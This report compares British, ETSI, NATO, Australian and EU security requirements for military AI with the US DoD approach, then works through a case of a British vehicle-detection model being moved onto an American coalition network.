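Britain's civilian departments have gone further than its defence ministry in publishing AI-specific security requirements. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) contains 13 principles. It builds on guidelines that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre issued in November 2023 with the endorsement of 19 international partners. The code became the basis for a European standard, EN 304 223, which the standards body ETSI adopted in December 2025. The standard, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), keeps the 13 principles and divides them into 72 provisions over five phases.

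| Phase | Principles | Provisions | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secure design | 4 | 26 | Analyse threats such as poisoning and model inversion |
| Secure development | 5 | 31 | Release cryptographic hashes so that others can verify a model |
| Secure deployment | 1 | 5 | Tell users about limitations and possible failures |
| Secure maintenance | 2 | 8 | Test a major update as if it were a new model |
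| Secure end of life | 1 | 2 | Securely delete data and configuration details |

Each principle names the parties mainly responsible for it, such as developers, system operators (who run the AI system) or data custodians (who control the data). This division helps when a model is purchased because, for example, developers must tell operators about threats they cannot resolve, and operators must tell users. A unit that bought a vehicle detector would therefore learn that paint could fool it, provided the developer had checked for that weakness.

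Some provisions are easier for an assessor to check than others. An assessor can easily confirm whether a developer has released a hash, but ETSI also requires developers and operators to ensure that systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks", without defining success. The record of defences against adaptive attacks suggests that few could truthfully claim to meet this requirement. The standard acknowledges that higher risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls. It lets operators consider cost when they choose controls, whereas CNSS does not accept lack of money as a reason to drop one.

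Neither the British code nor the ETSI standard is law. The code's "shall" requirements apply only to organizations that choose to follow it. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the ETSI standard and withdraw any conflicting standards, but companies have no such duty. Estonia's version, EVS's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), lists no EU directive or regulation as its basis. A buyer could still make the standard binding by writing it into a contract. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) reported in January that Britain would soon align its code with the standard, but in May the page for DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) showed no update.

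No public Ministry of Defence document seems to adopt either one. JSP 936 is older than both, but it requires teams to review the latest government and commercial standards and to consider even optional ones. A British team building a detector today would therefore need to consider the ETSI standard, though it could decide not to use it. The ministry has its own standard for the general security of suppliers. Since March 2026, suppliers have been able to offer a Defence Cyber Certification certificate as evidence that they apply the standard's controls, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Use of Defence Cyber Certification (DCC) as assurance of control requirements* (2026). The United States suspended its comparable requirement for outside certification four months later.

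### NATO, Australia and the EU exclusion

NATO's best-known publication on military AI is a set of principles for responsible use, issued in October 2021 and revised in July 2024. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, quotes the principle that "clear human responsibility shall apply", which an assessor could not test a model against. In November 2024, the Ministry of Defence reported that NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was working on more usable material, namely a certification standard for responsible AI and advice about managing risk. The Ministry's *Cloud security control requirements for handling of OFFICIAL MOD Information* (2024) also cites a NATO technical directive on protecting NATO information in public clouds. That directive covers the host, so it would not help anyone find a backdoor in a model.

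Australia's defence science agency published a method for ethical AI in 2021, with a checklist and a risk matrix, but it deals more with ethics than security. The practical security advice comes from the Australian Signals Directorate and its foreign partners, and applies to both civilian and military systems. The directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) published the same joint guidelines that Britain used for its code, and a companion publication covers using AI securely rather than developing it. The directorate's Information Security Manual, which covers government systems in general, is closer to the American process. It adapts NIST's risk management steps, and under it an authorising officer decides whether a system's remaining risk is acceptable.

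The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on a system's use, not its maker. If a company sold the same vehicle detector to an army and a police force, the act would apply only to the police sale.

### Three differences from the American approach

| Approach | Does it list specific controls? | Is there a separate assessment of the model? | Who may accept the remaining risk? |
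| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DoD tailoring guide | Yes, from SP 800-53 | Yes, through Assess Only | The host's authorizing official |
| British defence policy | No, the team chooses a framework | Tests and records for the model, but no separate security approval | The owner of each risk, with an SRO accountable overall |
| ETSI standard | 72 provisions, most of them general | Developers test before release and operators before deployment | The organization that runs the system |
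| NATO principles | No | Not specified | Not specified |
| Australian manual | Yes, for systems in general | No separate process for models | An authorising officer |

The first difference may be small in practice, because a British team can choose SP 800-53 and end up with the same controls as an American one. The third matters more, because a British SRO and an American authorizing official can read identical evidence, but neither can accept the risk on the other's behalf.

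### A British model on an American network

Suppose a British regiment has a vehicle detector that has worked well on exercises in Estonia, and an American brigade in the same coalition wants to run it on its own network. The British team has followed JSP 936 and chosen its security controls from SP 800-53.

Britain has to agree before the detector is transferred to the Americans. If the training footage was secret, the detector is too, and the British and American governments need rules for exchanging classified material, like the arrangements with Australia on the Ministry of Defence's *Industry Security Notice (ISN)* page. The Responsible AI Senior Officer should also be satisfied, as far as possible, that the Americans will use the detector in line with British policy.

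Evidence about the model file carries over best. If the British team supplies a signed hash, the Americans can confirm within minutes that they have the version the British tested. The record of where the training pictures came from, the model card and the list of known weaknesses remain true on any network. DoD asks for much the same information about any model, so the brigade's team could put these documents straight into the authorization package.

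Some attack test results carry over between allies. If 300 British attacks and 300 American attacks all failed, the upper bound on the success rate would drop from about 1% to about 0.5%, provided both teams used independent attacks of the same kind on the same model under the same conditions. If the American software shrinks each video frame before the detector receives it, the two teams have tested different systems and their results should not be combined. The British team would have to record its attacks in detail for the Americans to judge whether the tests were comparable.

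The brigade would have to redo everything that depends on its own network and mission:

- **The controls.** The Americans must compare the British safeguards with the CNSS baseline for their own system. Protections that the detector inherited from the British server stay behind with that server.
- **Tests on the new host.** The team must scan the software and measure the detector's performance with American cameras and processors, in the terrain where the brigade will operate.
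- **The decision.** The model has to complete Assess Only, and the American authorizing official must decide whether to accept the risk. DoD's pressure on officials to accept one another's evidence is aimed at its own organizations, so a British assessment can inform this decision but not settle it.

Some of this repetition is deliberate. The Ministry of Defence requires an analysis of the differences when AI moves from one operational system to another, and ETSI requires operators to rerun evaluations on released models they intend to use.

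The public British documents contain no procedure for warning the brigade if the regiment discovers poisoned footage six months later. They also do not establish who is responsible for the detector's mistakes if the brigade retrains it. In November 2024 the ministry described technical interoperability with partners as "a live discussion". Until the allies agree on common rules, the two units could agree in writing to tell each other about new weaknesses and changes to the model within a fixed number of days.

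Britain may import models more often than it exports them. In June 2026 the Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a letter from the defence secretary and senior leaders, promised to work with the US government on access to American frontier models. British policy is stricter about imports than exports. The responsible officer "must", rather than "should", be satisfied that a foreign model meets British policy, and the process includes a statement of ethical assurance. The ministry also plans to explore, with the UK's AI Security Institute, ways to "rapidly evaluate any model, from any supplier for any task". That would help with models that arrive without documentation, but evaluators who cannot inspect the weights or training data would have the same trouble finding a backdoor as DoD's own assessors.
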